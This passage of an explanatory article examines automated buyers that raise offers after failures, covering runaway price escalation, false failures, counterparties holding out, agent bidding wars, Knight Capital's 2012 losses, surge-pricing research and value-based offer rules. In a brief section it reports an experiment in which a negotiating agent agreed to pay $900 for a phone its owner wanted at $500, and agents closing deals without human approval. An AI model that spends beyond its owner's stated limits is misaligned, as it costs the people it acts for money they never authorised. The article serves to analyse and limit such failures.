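# Automated buyers that raise their offers after failure: how prices run away, how counterparties exploit it, and how to limit it

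## What happens when an automated buyer answers failure with a higher offer

An automated buyer is software that has a budget and makes offers for goods, work or advertising without asking a person each time. The counterparty is the person, firm or program that can accept or refuse the offer. Many automated buyers raise their offer after one fails, and this is often how they find a price that both sides accept. Sometimes the offers keep rising even though raising them no longer improves the chance of a worthwhile deal, which is called runaway escalation. It can cost a lot of money in a short time, because software can repeat and raise an offer much faster than a person would.

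Several markets had automated buyers by late 2026. Delivery and ride-hailing platforms use them to set pay for couriers and drivers. Advertisers use autobidders, programs that turn a budget and a target into bids in individual ad auctions. Amazon's marketplace for business software now lets customers give AI agents a budget for certain products and choose which purchases need a person's approval, Shao reported on 19 November in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (2026). An executive at the compliance firm Vanta told Shao that agents would take over more of the small, high-volume purchases, while people would stay involved in deals of seven figures and up. Agents also negotiate supplier contracts (PYMNTS, *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t*, 2026) and can fill a grocery cart and pay for it if the retailer allows it (PYMNTS, *Walmart and Home Depot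 Set the Rules for AI Shoppers*, 2026).

Some of these agents buy at posted prices, so they have no offer to raise. They can still retry a failed purchase or switch to a more expensive product, which causes similar problems.

### One delivery, step by step

Suppose an agent has to get a parcel from a depot to an office by 6 p.m. Agents already buy this kind of work. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, gives collecting a package as an example of a possible job. Whoever posts the job sets the budget, and people nearby apply. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

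If no courier takes the parcel, a member of staff can fetch it by taxi for $20. The delivery is therefore worth at most $20 to the agent's owner, so the ceiling, the most the agent may pay in this one deal, is $20. The budget is the total money available over a period or a set of deals, here $200 for the week. An agent with a budget but no ceiling could spend the whole $200 on one parcel without breaking any instruction.

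The couriers have limits too. A reservation price is the worst price a party would still accept, which is the highest price for a buyer and the lowest for a seller or worker. Suppose the lowest reservation price among couriers near the depot is $11. The agent can't see that number, so it has to find it by making offers.

1. The agent posts the job at $5.
2. Five minutes pass and nobody accepts. The agent records a failure. (In other markets the failure signal might be an explicit refusal, a lost auction or an error from a payment system.)
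3. The agent applies its raise rule, which fixes when the next offer goes up, by how much, and when to stop. This one adds 20% after each failure.
4. The agent posts the job at $6 and waits again.
5. The loop ends when a courier accepts or when the next raise would go past the ceiling.

The agent offers $5, $6, $7.20, $8.64, $10.37 and $12.44, and the courier accepts the last one. The five failed offers took 25 minutes. The owner pays $1.44 more than the courier's reservation price and $7.56 less than the taxi fare. If every courier had wanted more than $20, the agent would have stopped at $17.92, because the next offer of $21.50 would have exceeded the taxi fare, and used the taxi instead.

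All this depends on somebody telling the agent what the deal is worth. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave each of 69 employees an agent with $100 to spend and let the agents trade the employees' belongings for a week. In the run that counted, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without human approval. They had learned what their owners wanted from interviews of under ten minutes. One participant ended up with the same snowboard he already owned. A second snowboard is presumably worth much less to him than the first, but his agent had no figure for that.

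Stating the number may not be enough either. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone that its owner hoped to buy for $500.

### The arithmetic of a rule with no ceiling

Without a ceiling, step 5 ends only when a counterparty accepts the offer. If the first offer is *p* and each failure raises it by a fraction *r*, the offer after *n* failures is *p*(1 + *r*)ⁿ. The table compares three raise rules, each starting from $5.

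| Failures so far | Add $1 each time | Add 20% each time | Double each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 | $5.00 | $5 |
| 1 | $6 | $6.00 | $10 |
| 5 | $10 | $12.44 | $160 |
| 10 | $15 | $30.96 | $5,120 |
| 20 | $25 | $191.69 | $5,242,880 |

The first raise is $1 in both the second and third columns, and those two rules would be hard to tell apart for the first few failures. After ten failures, the 20% rule has raised the offer to about $31, one and a half times what the parcel is worth, and doubling has raised it to $5,120. The 20% rule also passes $5,120, on the 39th failure.

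With five minutes between offers, 39 failures take three and a quarter hours, long enough for somebody to notice, but with thirty seconds between offers they take under twenty minutes. A person haggling over a parcel would have given up or become suspicious well before the 39th failure, but a raise rule stops or flags a problem only if somebody has programmed it to.

### Why a higher offer is often right

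An offer below every available courier's reservation price can never succeed, however many times the agent repeats it. Here, refusing to go above $5 leaves the parcel at the depot all afternoon and leads to a $20 taxi ride.

A buyer can have a second reason to raise its offer after a refusal, even when the refusal reveals nothing about the going rate. In *Sequential Offering in On-Demand Platforms*, Ma, Ma and Romero (2026) study a platform that approaches workers one at a time and makes each a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. They note that platforms in food delivery, ride-sharing, freight and healthcare staffing often raise the wage after each rejection. In their model, a worker accepts if the offer covers that worker's costs. The platform can observe some of these costs, such as the distance to the job, but knows only how the rest vary across workers.

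The best offer to each worker then equals the value of the completed job minus the gain the platform can still expect from workers it has not yet asked. That expected gain falls as fewer workers remain, so the best total offer rises or stays the same.

A small example shows the pattern. Three couriers are available for the $20 parcel, and each one's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $20. Work backwards from the end:

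- Nobody stands behind the third courier, so the best offer to the third is the full $20. The expected gain at that point is $10.
- The second courier should get $20 minus that $10, which is $10. With two couriers still to ask, the expected gain is $12.50.
- The first courier should get $20 minus $12.50, which is $7.50.

So the buyer offers $7.50, then $10, then $20, and then stops, because no offer above the value of the job is worth making. This sequence gives the buyer and courier the largest combined gain. A buyer counting only its own money would do best with lower offers, about $6.09, $7.50 and $10, though these also rise.

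Raising the offer after a rejection can fill the job but give it to a worse-placed worker. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a platform first offers $5, which every worker rejects, and then $10, which most accept. If the platform asks the best-placed worker first, that worker gets the $5 offer and a worse-placed one gets the job. They prove that, for a broad class of cost patterns, the platform should still ask the best-placed worker first and fix the problem by setting its offers properly.

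The model assumes that each worker gets only one offer, so a worker who refuses never sees the higher one. But the agent with the parcel posts its offers publicly, so couriers who ignored $6 can see the offer rise to $7.20.

### Three ways the loop goes wrong

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the courier who would go for $11, the offers now reach $17.92 and no one accepts. Couriers may be scarce that evening, in which case $17.92 was a reasonable offer and the taxi is the right choice. Otherwise, there are three likely explanations. The agent's log, which lists the rising offers with a failure beside each, may look the same under all of them.

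**Some failures are not caused by a low offer.** The posting may have the wrong address, or the depot may have closed. Or a courier may have accepted at $12.44 but the confirmation was lost, so the agent is now advertising a second, more expensive trip for a parcel already on its way. A failure signal that does not reflect a low price is a false failure, and raising the offer does not help. If the confirmation was lost, the buyer may end up paying for the same delivery twice.

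A purchase can stall for reasons that a higher offer would not fix. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that a $40 post office pickup on RentAHuman drew 30 applicants but remained undone. Since 30 people were already willing to go for $40, offering $50 probably would not have helped. In a June 2026 survey that Shao cites, 39% of business software buyers named IT security reviews as the biggest source of delay after they had chosen a vendor. Offering the vendor more money would not speed up the buyer's own security team.

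**The counterparty is holding out.** Holding out means refusing an acceptable offer because you expect a better one. The courier would accept $12.44 but waits five minutes for $14.93. Another courier may take the job first, so holding out works best where there are few couriers or where they all wait together. Food-delivery couriers have some reason to expect a raise. In *How Dasher Pay Works*, DoorDash promises higher base pay on offers that are less popular with couriers, and one driver told the Asbury Park Press that base pay climbs as more drivers decline (*What do DoorDash drivers get paid*, 2024).

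The raise rule produces these failures. If the agent had a reputation for never going above its first offer, the courier would have no reason to wait. Larger raises make waiting more attractive, which leads to more refusals and therefore more raises. A refusal at $12.44 also no longer shows that the courier's reservation price is above $12.44, because the courier may be waiting for a higher offer.

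**Another automated system is reacting to the raises.** Suppose two agents each have a parcel to send, but only one courier is free. Each agent responds to losing the courier by offering 20% more than the other. After ten raises between them, the offer stands at $30.96, though the courier would have accepted $11, and there is still only one courier. Either agent would find this hard to spot from its own failures, because it really did lose to a higher offer each time. A seller's pricing program can have the same effect if it raises the asking price each time a buyer's offer goes up.

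Competition between agents does not always push prices up sharply. In Project Deal, one agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, several parties bid, and it sold for $65. In a parallel run, an agent using a weaker model sold the same ruby for $35. Nobody could step in during a bidding war, and Anthropic says this is not how it thinks agents should operate in the real world. But the agents had modest funds, the market was a friendly one among colleagues, and the owners had said beforehand what they wanted to pay. The rise from $60 to $65 is therefore little evidence of how two purchasing systems with large budgets and no price ceiling would behave.

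Each case needs a different response. If the failure was false, the agent should find out what happened and perhaps repeat the old offer. If the counterparty is holding out for more, the owner has to make waiting less profitable. If two systems are pushing each other up, one of them has to stop. A ceiling limits the damage in all three cases, but only on each individual deal. An agent that has lost track of its own purchases can still pay $17.92 over and over.

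### What the owner has to decide

Anyone who gives an agent money and a raise rule, or has to judge whether such an agent is safe to use, faces these decisions, roughly in this order:

1. How will the agent tell a price that was too low from some other kind of failure?
2. What is the first offer, how large is each raise, and where do the raises stop?
3. Can counterparties earn more by refusing, and have people in similar markets learned to do so?
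4. Which other automated systems, including rival bidders in ad auctions, might react to the raises?
5. What does the agent actually do in tests when its offers keep failing?
6. Which spending limits, meaning restrictions on payments enforced by a system the agent cannot change, will hold if the agent gets it wrong?
7. Who watches for a runaway, who can stop it, and who bears the loss?

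## Checking whether a failed offer means the price was too low

In the parcel example, the agent treats five minutes without a courier as a sign that it offered too little. The delay has at least five other possible explanations, and for most of them a higher offer wastes money. A few quick checks, most of them free, can help the agent tell these explanations apart.

| Possible cause | Cheap check | What to do if the check confirms it |
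|---|---|---|
| The price is too low | Ask for a reason, or look at what similar jobs nearby pay | Raise the offer, up to the ceiling |
| Nobody saw the offer | Look up how many couriers opened the posting | Post it again or elsewhere at the same price |
| The request is impossible | Compare the address, opening hours and deadline with the original instructions | Correct the request and keep the price |
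| There is no supply at any price | See whether any courier is on duty near the depot | Wait, or use the taxi |
| The failure is false | Search for an accepted job or a payment with the same reference number | Stop, because a courier already has the job |
| Couriers are holding out | Keep the price fixed for another round | Go on keeping it fixed |

The agent should first search for a job that somebody has accepted, since it may already owe them money. The check for couriers holding out for a higher offer is the weakest, because a courier who accepts the unchanged offer in the next round may have been waiting for a raise or may have only just come on duty.

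Some sellers report why an offer failed. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, lets customers set a maximum price for spare machines. AWS's *Get the status of a Spot Instance request* lists the codes that a customer can look up when a request hasn't gone through. One code means that the customer's maximum is below the current price. Others mean that AWS has too few free machines, the requested location doesn't exist, or AWS had an internal error. Raising the maximum fixes only the first problem, so an agent should read the code before every raise.

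### How much silence tells the agent

Couriers rarely send codes and often send nothing. The agent can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability after new evidence, to work out what to conclude from that. The numbers here are made up for illustration.

Suppose the owner considers only three causes and, before hearing anything, assigns a 50% chance that the price is too low, a 30% chance that nobody saw the posting, and a 20% chance that the request is impossible. The owner also estimates how often each cause would produce silence. A low price leads to silence only 30% of the time, because couriers who dislike a price often say so or ask for more. An unseen posting leads to silence 90% of the time and to an error message from the platform otherwise. An impossible request leads to silence half the time, because some couriers write to ask about the address.

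Multiply each starting chance by the chance of silence, then divide by the total of the three results, 0.52:

| Cause | Starting chance | Chance of silence | Product | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price too low | 50% | 0.3 | 0.15 | 29% |
| Offer not seen | 30% | 0.9 | 0.27 | 52% |
| Request impossible | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 19% |

So silence makes it less likely that the price was too low, and a raise rule that counts every silence as more evidence of a low price is wrong. If the agent posts the job again at $5 and again hears nothing, the chance that the price is too low falls to about 13%, provided that one silence doesn't affect the chance of the next.

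A raise looks sensible if a courier explicitly replies "too low". Say a courier sends that message 40% of the time when the price is the problem, 5% of the time when the request is impossible, and never when nobody saw the posting. The products are then 0.20, 0.01 and 0, and the chance that the price was too low is 0.20 ÷ 0.21, or about 95%. However, a courier who is holding out for more would send the same message, so it helps rule out a technical fault much more than it helps rule out bargaining.

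The result also depends heavily on how people in the market refuse. On a job board, workers who dislike the price may scroll past without replying. If a low price always produces silence, then after one silence the chance that the price was too low is 57% instead of 29%. An owner can estimate how often low prices draw explicit refusals by checking old logs for jobs that were taken after a raise and counting how many had been explicitly refused first.

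The agent can use the same arithmetic to choose its next check. After one unanswered offer, the most likely cause is that nobody saw the posting, so the agent should look at the view counter. If couriers did open the posting, the chance that the price was too low rises from 29% to 60%. If the address and opening hours are also correct, a low price is the only one of the three causes left.

### Knight Capital and the orders that had already gone through

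A false failure can be much more expensive than a second courier. On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software kept sending orders that exchanges had already filled. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the incident in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

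Knight had a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. An old function in this program, Power Peg, used to count the shares traded and stop when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran the program, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending small orders no matter how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information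 never reached the program sending the small orders.

Knight had received 212 customer orders of this kind. In about 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, almost 19,000 trades per order. It was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and it had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

Nothing in the SEC's account suggests that Knight's program raised its offers after a failure. Repeating the orders was enough to move the market. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%.

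Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that identified the error, but staff didn't usually read messages of that type. Later, while trying to stop the orders, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which let more customer orders set off Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC said Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving its program with the orders that entered it. The same check would suit the parcel agent, because one parcel should lead to one accepted courier. Knight later paid $12 million to settle SEC charges that it had broken a rule requiring brokers to control such risks before orders reach the market.

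A smaller version of the problem can happen with rented computers. One AWS code means the customer has cancelled a request but the machine is still running. An agent that cancels a request and orders again at a higher price, without checking for that code, may pay for two machines.

### Does paying more end a real shortage?

If the checks show that the posting is visible, the request is correct and couriers are scarce, a higher offer might bring more couriers to the depot, or it might just take a courier away from another buyer.

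Ride-hailing provides the most detailed evidence. When drivers are scarce relative to requests, an algorithm adds a surge fee to the fare. In the 2010s Uber did this by multiplying the standard fare, for example by 1.8. The higher fare can attract more drivers and persuade some riders to wait or take the train. Both effects make it easier for the remaining riders to get a car, but only the first increases the number of cars.

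At 1:24 a.m. on 1 January 2015, a technical fault switched off surge pricing across New York City for 26 minutes. Fares fell from 2.7 times the standard rate to the standard rate during one of the busiest hours of the year. In *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, Hall, Kendrick and Nosko report that riders took all the available cars, expected waiting times rose sharply and most people were left without a ride. Hall and Kendrick worked for Uber. Nosko, an economist at the University of Chicago, used Uber's data but was not paid by the company.

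The fault was an accident, so demand was presumably much the same just before and just after it began. The outage is therefore good evidence that high fares had been holding back requests. It provides little evidence about drivers, because the same fault stopped Uber from collecting data on how many were working. Hall and colleagues think the number "likely dwindled".

Their evidence on supply comes from a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden in March 2015. Four times the usual number of people opened the app afterwards, the multiplier reached 1.8, and the number of drivers in the area as much as doubled. The average wait was 2.6 minutes. But they acknowledge that drivers who knew a concert was ending may have come even without surge pricing.

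Another fault at Uber gives better evidence on whether drivers move towards higher fares. Some drivers in ten cities temporarily lost the map showing where surge pricing was in force. Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018), in a study that Uber publishes on its website, used the outage to estimate the map's effect. They found that seeing the map explained between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves, drew them towards areas with higher fares, and increased their revenue on surge trips by up to 70%. The results don't show that more people started driving, and drivers who move to a surge area are no longer available in the area they left.

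*Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2015), a Northeastern University study done with US government science funding and without Uber's help, got a less favourable result. The researchers ran 43 simulated copies of the Uber app in Manhattan and San Francisco for four weeks. They compared periods when neighbouring areas had the same multiplier with periods when one area's multiplier was at least 0.2 higher. In all six areas, the share of newly appearing cars was larger during a surge, by 3.7% on average, but in five of the six, more of the cars already there drove away. Rider demand fell sharply. Wilson told ProPublica that a surge "just kills demand", so drivers leave. An Uber spokeswoman said the study used "extremely limited, public data" and that surge pricing did attract drivers (ProPublica's *Uber's Surge Pricing May Not Lead to a Surge in Drivers*).

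Uber was right that the data were limited. The app showed only available cars, and Chen and colleagues couldn't follow individual drivers or tell a car that had picked up a rider from one that had gone offline. Still, the two studies needn't contradict each other. The map may attract some drivers while the higher fares put off so many riders that other drivers leave for lack of work.

Time and distance probably matter too. Before a software bug made the app's prices jumpier, about 40% of surges in the Northeastern data lasted only five minutes, so a driver across town would often arrive after the higher fare had ended. Ashkrof, Correia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers*, asked drivers to choose between hypothetical options and found that surge pricing attracted them but distance put them off.

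Over months, higher pay can have a larger effect. A Chinese ride-hailing company introduced surge pricing in Guangzhou in October 2019, two months before nearby Shenzhen. UCLA Anderson Review's *Surge Pricing's Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers* reports that university researchers found about 20% more drivers then worked at peak times in Guangzhou than in Shenzhen. Each driver completed fewer trips and earned less per day, but average weekly revenue rose because they worked more days.

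**Why putting off some riders can help the rest.** If fares are too low in a shortage, almost every driver is busy, so the nearest free one may be far away. Drivers then spend much of their time travelling to pickups. In a model by Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, the number of trips completed per minute is

(*L* − *I*) / (*t* + *T*)

where *L* is the number of drivers working, *I* the number who are idle, *t* the length of a trip in minutes and *T* the time needed to reach the rider.

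In another example with invented numbers, 100 drivers make 15-minute trips. When 20 are idle and pickups take 5 minutes, the 80 busy drivers each take 20 minutes per rider, so they complete 4 trips a minute. If demand leaves only 5 idle and pickups take 15 minutes, the 95 busy drivers each take 30 minutes per rider and complete only about 3.2 trips a minute. Raising the fare cuts requests, which shortens pickups and lets the drivers complete more trips. Knoepfle worked for Uber, and the three used Uber data from Manhattan to test the model.

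In *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing*, Castillo (2025) estimated a model of demand, supply and matching from Uber data and used it to compare surge pricing with a single price level that Uber would set for all times and places. In the published version, surge pricing increases the total gain from the market by 2.15% of gross revenue. Riders gain 3.57%, while drivers lose 0.98% and Uber's current profits fall by 0.50%.

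Earlier versions gave different totals, from 1.59% in Castillo's October 2020 draft to 3.66% in the 2019 abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who benefits from Uber surge pricing* (2019). In all of them, riders gain and drivers and Uber lose, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Castillo is a university economist but thanks several people at Uber for making the project possible.

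According to the 2020 draft, drivers lose because surge pricing lets Uber charge less on average. With a single price, Uber would have to charge more all day to avoid breakdowns at busy times. The study therefore supports prices that fall again when the shortage ends, but not a rule that only raises offers.

These studies mostly describe an older version of Uber. The company now makes drivers an upfront offer for each trip, and its chief executive told investors in February 2024 that it could do better at targeting trips to particular drivers, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*.

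A higher offer for a single parcel can quickly attract a courier who is already near the depot, perhaps by drawing them away from another buyer. It can attract a courier from farther away only if they can arrive before 6 p.m. and trust that the offer will still be open. It won't recruit new couriers in an afternoon. Before raising the offer, the agent should therefore check how many couriers could arrive in time. It should also take into account that workers sometimes create a shortage on purpose to push up pay.

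### Computer networks back off after a failure

Senders on computer networks respond to failure in the opposite way, by sending less. A computer sending a file divides it into packets and waits for the receiver to acknowledge them. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, the sender has to infer the cause, much as the parcel agent does.

Senders on the early internet often mistook late packets for lost ones. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, describes a collapse in October 1986, when the speed between two sites 400 yards apart fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. This happened partly because the timers didn't allow for how much delays vary on a busy network, so senders sent second copies of packets that were merely late. The copies made the network even busier.

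Jacobson's solution first works out why an acknowledgement is missing. Its improved timer accounts for variation in delays, so a missing acknowledgement almost always means a lost packet. On most routes, damage destroys far less than 1% of packets, so a lost packet probably means that the network is overcrowded. The sender then cuts the amount of data it has in transit to a fraction of what it was, and cuts it again if the losses continue. If it has to resend the same packet more than once, it waits longer each time.

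A buyer can't apply this rule to every failure. Sending less relieves a crowded network, but a lower offer won't attract a courier who already thinks $5 is too little. Backing off also works best when everybody does it, and a buyer who backs off alone may lose the courier to a competitor who doesn't.

The network rule suits failures in which the other side is overloaded or broken, as when a payment system returns errors or a cloud provider has no free machines. The agent should then keep its offer the same, check that the last attempt didn't go through, and wait one minute before trying again, then two, then four, until the deadline.

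Jacobson also has a rule for speeding up again. While packets are getting through, the sender increases the amount in transit by small fixed steps. Jacobson warns against multiplying the amount by a constant factor, because it then grows so fast that the sender is bound to overshoot. The parcel agent's offers grow this way because it raises them by 20% each time.

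## Choosing the first offer, the size of each raise and the stopping point

Once the agent has ruled out the other causes of failure, it must choose a first offer, the size of each raise and a stopping point. These depend mainly on what the job is worth and how many chances remain to fill it. We assume for now that couriers accept any offer that covers their reservation price, because couriers who wait for the next offer require different rules.

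### Working backwards from the last courier

In the earlier example of the $20 parcel, three couriers each get one offer. Their reservation prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $20, so an offer of *w* dollars succeeds with probability *w*/20. If the agent counts only its owner's money, we can work backwards from the third courier to find that the best offers are $6.09, $7.50 and $10.

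- **Third courier.** The owner gains 20 − *w* if the courier accepts, so the expected gain is (20 − *w*) × *w*/20. This is highest at *w* = $10, where the owner has an even chance of gaining $10. The third courier is therefore worth $5 to the owner.
- **Second courier.** A refusal now leaves the agent with the third courier, worth $5. An acceptance improves on that by 15 − *w*, and (15 − *w*) × *w*/20 is highest at $7.50. The expected gain with two couriers left is $7.81.
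- **First courier.** An acceptance improves on $7.81 by 12.19 − *w*, so the best offer is half of $12.19, or about $6.09. The expected gain from the whole sequence is $9.67.

At each step the best offer is (*v* − *V*)/2, where *v* is the value of the job and *V* is the expected gain from the couriers still to come. *V* falls with every refusal, so the offers rise.

There is a 22% chance that all three couriers refuse and the parcel goes by taxi. The agent could nearly eliminate that risk by offering the third courier $19, but it would then save its owner only $1, so it stops at half the ceiling.

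The calculation doesn't use the budget, so the last offer is $10 whether the buyer has $200 or $20,000. If the job were worth $12, the offers would be $4.45, $5.10 and $6.00.

With more couriers, the agent should start with a lower offer but finish at the same one. With ten, it should start at $2.78 and finish at $10. The first raise is 8% and the last is 33%, so no fixed percentage would reproduce this sequence.

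The stopping point depends on couriers' reservation prices. If these ranged from $10 to $20, the best last offer would be $15. But the owner needs only a rough estimate of that range. If prices actually range from $0 to $30 and the agent makes the offers calculated for $0 to $20, it gains $7.31 on average, only six cents less than with the best possible offers.

### Whom to ask first

Couriers are rarely identical. Suppose the three have travel costs of $0, $2 and $4, which the agent can work out from their locations, and each also has a private cost that is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20. The best offer to each courier is then halfway between that courier's travel cost and $20 − *V*.

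| Order | Offers | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest courier first | $7.03, $9.40, $12.00 | $8.41 |
| Farthest courier first | $8.44, $8.50, $10.00 | $8.10 |

Asking the nearest courier first is better here, even though that courier sees the lowest offer. Ma and colleagues prove that the best-placed worker should come first if private costs meet two conditions. Higher costs must be no more common than lower ones, and the curve showing how common each cost is must flatten out as costs rise. An even spread of costs qualifies, and so does one where most workers are cheap and a few are expensive. If the buyer counts only its own money, the proof covers fewer patterns but still includes an even spread.

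The order can be wrong when the average cost is below the median, which happens when a few workers are far cheaper than the rest. With two well-suited workers, the buyer should then sometimes approach the slightly worse one first and keep the better one in reserve. Ma and colleagues searched for cases where the order does badly, and the largest loss they found with eight workers was 11.4% of the combined gain. They also prove that the loss can never exceed 46.7%. An owner who can't check the conditions can reasonably start with the best-placed courier.

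The result also requires private costs to be independent and the agent to know their distribution. Rain breaks independence because it raises every courier's costs at once. The first courier's refusal is then evidence that the second courier's costs are also high, which can justify a larger raise than the formula gives.

### Raising the offer as the deadline approaches

An agent that posts a job publicly doesn't know how many couriers will see it, but it does know how much time is left. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, gave a formula for software that concedes as time passes. For a buyer it is

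offer(*t*) = *min* + α(*t*) × (*max* − *min*)

α(*t*) = κ + (1 − κ) × (*t*/*T*)^(1/β)

- *t* is the time since the first offer, and *T* is the time by which the buyer needs an agreement.
- *min* and *max* are the lowest and highest prices the buyer is prepared to offer.
- α(*t*) is the share of the distance from *min* to *max* that the buyer has conceded so far.
- κ, between 0 and 1, is the share it concedes in its very first offer.
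- β sets the pace. Below 1, the buyer concedes little until the deadline is close. Above 1, it concedes most of the distance early.

Suppose the agent has an hour, *min* is $5, *max* is $20 and κ is 0. It updates its offer every five minutes.

| Minutes | Slow conceder (β = 0.2) | Steady conceder (β = 1) | Fast conceder (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 5 | $5.00 | $6.25 | $14.13 |
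| 15 | $5.01 | $8.75 | $16.37 |
| 30 | $5.47 | $12.50 | $18.06 |
| 45 | $8.56 | $16.25 | $19.16 |
| 50 | $11.03 | $17.50 | $19.46 |
| 60 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |

A courier who would go for $11 accepts the fast conceder's $14.13 after five minutes and the slow conceder's $11.03 after fifty. Slow conceding saves $3.10 but takes 45 minutes longer, so it's a poor choice if the courier might take another job in the meantime. *T* must also leave enough time for the trip, so an agent with a 6 p.m. delivery deadline must reach agreement well before then.

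The formula does not depend on why earlier offers failed, and the offer always reaches *max* at the deadline, so the choice of *max* is critical. If the owner enters the weekly budget of $200 instead of the ceiling, the slow conceder offers $83.37 after fifty minutes.

Later work on crowdsourcing sites, where people do small online tasks for pay, tied the price to the number of unfinished tasks as well as the time. *What's the Right Price?* (Faridani, Hartmann and Ipeirotis, 2011) was an early attempt to price such tasks. According to *Finish Them!* (Gao and Parameswaran, 2014), its method searched for the lowest price at which a batch should finish on time and then kept that price fixed.

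Gao and Parameswaran divided the time before the deadline into short intervals and worked backwards, as in the three-courier example, to find the best price for every combination of tasks and time remaining. The price rises when workers take tasks more slowly than expected and falls when they take them faster, which saves money that a rule reacting only to failures would miss.

In a simulation based on a month of data from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a buyer with one fixed price had to pay 16 cents per task to be 99.9% sure of finishing 200 tasks in 24 hours. The moving price averaged just over 12 cents. It also worked well when the buyer had misjudged how workers respond to pay, because it rose automatically. But both methods did badly on 1 January, when worker arrivals differed from the forecast all day.

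In live trials, workers compared 5,000 pairs of photographs. With a moving price, the work cost $3.20 on average and was finished within six hours, while with a fixed price it cost $5 and took eight hours. The $5 figure comes from a single run on a different day, so the live saving is less certain than the simulated one.

The same study shows that changing prices along the way brings almost no benefit if the buyer has a fixed sum for the whole batch and wants it done soon but has no deadline. If the buyer instead sets every price at the start, using at most two different prices, the batch finishes about as quickly on average.

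### Doubling, fixed percentages and the value of the job

The next table applies four rules to the original three couriers. The first three rules make the same offers whatever the job is worth, while the fourth recalculates its offers from the job's value.

| Rule | Offers for the $20 job | Chance of filling it | Average gain, $20 job | Average gain, $12 job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double from $5 | $5, $10, $20 | 100% | $7.50 | −$0.50 |
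| Add 20% from $5 | $5, $6, $7.20 | 66% | $9.32 | $4.01 |
| Stay at $7.40 | $7.40 each time | 75% | $9.45 | $3.45 |
| Value-based | $6.09, $7.50, $10 | 78% | $9.67 | $4.09 |

Doubling always fills the job but gives up much of the gain, and it loses money on the $12 job. The best fixed price, $7.40, comes within 22 cents of the value-based rule on the $20 job. In this example, getting the general price level right matters much more than choosing the exact raises.

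The 20% rule looks good partly because $5 happens to be a sensible first offer. If it starts at $2, its average gain on the $20 job falls to $5.65. Doubling from $2 gains an average of $8.14, because it makes up for a low first offer much faster. Doubling can therefore suit an owner who has little idea of the going rate, as long as the agent stops at a price based on the job's value.

**Why doubling looks safer than it is.** Gamblers have long used the same rule, doubling the stake after each loss. Suppose someone with $155 bets $5 on a fair coin and keeps doubling until the first win. One time in 32, the gambler loses five bets in a row and the whole $155. The other 31 times, the gambler wins $5. The average gain is zero, just as it is for a single $5 bet, but the gambler has exchanged frequent small losses for a rare large one that only unlimited money would remove.

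Doubling can also raise the average cost. Suppose every courier who sees the parcel job would take it for $5, but a fault hides each posting half the time. The agent doubles its offer after each failure and has a budget of $200 but no ceiling. It pays $5 half the time, $10 a quarter of the time and so on, up to $160 one time in 64. It also fails altogether one time in 64, because the next offer would be $320. It pays $20 or less in seven cases out of eight, so a short log would probably look fine. But the average payment is $15, three times what the agent would pay by repeating the $5 offer, with the same chance of success. With a budget of $2,000, the average would be $22.50. A limit on total spending caps the worst payment but doesn't prevent the agent from overpaying.

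**Value-based pay at a larger scale.** *Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (Nouli, Parmentier and Schiffer, 2025) studies a platform with many open requests at once. Its pay rule starts with what the platform earns on a request, then subtracts a margin for the platform and the value of keeping the request open for a later worker. If the request is about to expire, the rule adds the penalty for leaving it undone. As in the three-courier example, pay rises as the alternatives run out.

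The tests used real Manhattan taxi trips and simulated drivers to compare it with two simpler rules. One rule paid a fixed share of the platform's earnings on each request, and the other combined earnings, distance and penalty with a boost just before expiry.

When drivers cared strongly about location, the two simpler rules paid them an average of 25.6 and 18.3 monetary units more than the job's known features justified, compared with 3.1 under the value-based rule. A similar share of drivers worked under all three rules. On a scale where 100 means perfect foresight and zero means serving nobody, the value-based rule scored 85 and the others 60 and 65.

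The value-based rule had an advantage because the simulated drivers chose jobs according to the same kind of mathematical model that the rule assumes. In another simulation, it treated three different groups of workers as one and scored about 76, below both simpler rules. The most harmful mistake was overestimating how much workers liked the jobs, because the platform then offered too little and in extreme cases filled almost no jobs. An owner with little data on the local couriers may do better with a simple rule and a ceiling.

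### Can the agent lower its offer again next time?

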